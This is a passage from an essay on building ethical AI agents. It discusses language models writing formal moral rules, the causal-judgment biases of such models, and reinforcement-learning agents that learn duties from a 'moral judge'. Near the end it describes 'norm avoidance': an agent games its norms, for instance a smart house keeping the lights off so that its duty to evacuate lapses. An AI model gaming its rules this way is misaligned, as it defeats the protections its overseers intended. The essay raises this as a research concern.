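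Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers rather than failures to answer. For Sonnet, wrong answers accounted for 2.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of error. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes. The models had 100 training examples with known answers to test their rules against, and the datasets supplied the scene descriptions.

Neither kind of help is usually available for a moral problem. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects that tests of language models' ethics often use scenarios that contain only the relevant details, so the model doesn't have to find them. Picking those details out of a messy situation is a separate skill, and a modeller needs it to choose variables.

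The causal links may also be unreliable. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found that language models with safety training often rejected valid causal claims. In a causal model written for an ethical program, a missing link from an act to a harm would make the act look harmless.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model, Gemma-4 31B, finds dilemmas in a text and writes the two competing duties as constraints for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. The model's instructions are to make the duties exclude each other where possible, for example by writing one as "X" and the other as "not X". Whoever writes the prompt therefore does part of the modeller's work, and any conflict the solver finds may reflect the instructions as much as the text.

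Language models can therefore do much of the work of writing rules, but they do not settle what the rules should count as bad. A current language model could probably write the smart home's four equations correctly. It could also put the −1 on the lights, as the experts did, and the solver would report no error. The mistake would be found only if someone had included a fire at night among the test cases and stated that the house must evacuate. People may do better to write such cases and requirements themselves, and let a language model write the description that has to satisfy them.

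### Reasons learned from feedback

Another approach is to let an agent act and correct it when it goes wrong. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing in its way or have fallen into the river. If the agent passes a drowning person without stopping, a "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the system, tells it that it had a reason to help. The agent then adds a rule that it has a duty to rescue anyone in the water. In the same way, it can learn not to push people off the bridge, and learn which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both.

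The smart home would have been easy to correct this way. After one simulated fire, a judge could have told it that a fire is a reason to evacuate, without knowing anything about means and side effects. The learned rules are also explicit, so people can read them. But the agent learns only from the cases it meets, so a missing rule may go unnoticed until there is a real fire.

Feedback also shifts the moral choices to the judge. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. She calls this reasoning arguably sound, but a judge who believed in double effect might well have taught the agent the opposite. In her experiments the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the agent was learning what a programmer had already written down. The agent's rules also lead straight from facts to duties,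 so the duty to rescue would apply even if the drowning person were almost certainly beyond help. Dargasz discusses the rules' neglect of consequences and probabilities as a possible objection.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines a learning agent with advisers who argue about which norms apply. People often have to write those norms by hand, and finding all the exceptions is even harder, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts the reasons behind the advisers' decisions. He also warns of what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms much as other agents game their rewards. For example, if a house's duty to evacuate people lapsed whenever they could not see, the house might learn to keep the lights off.
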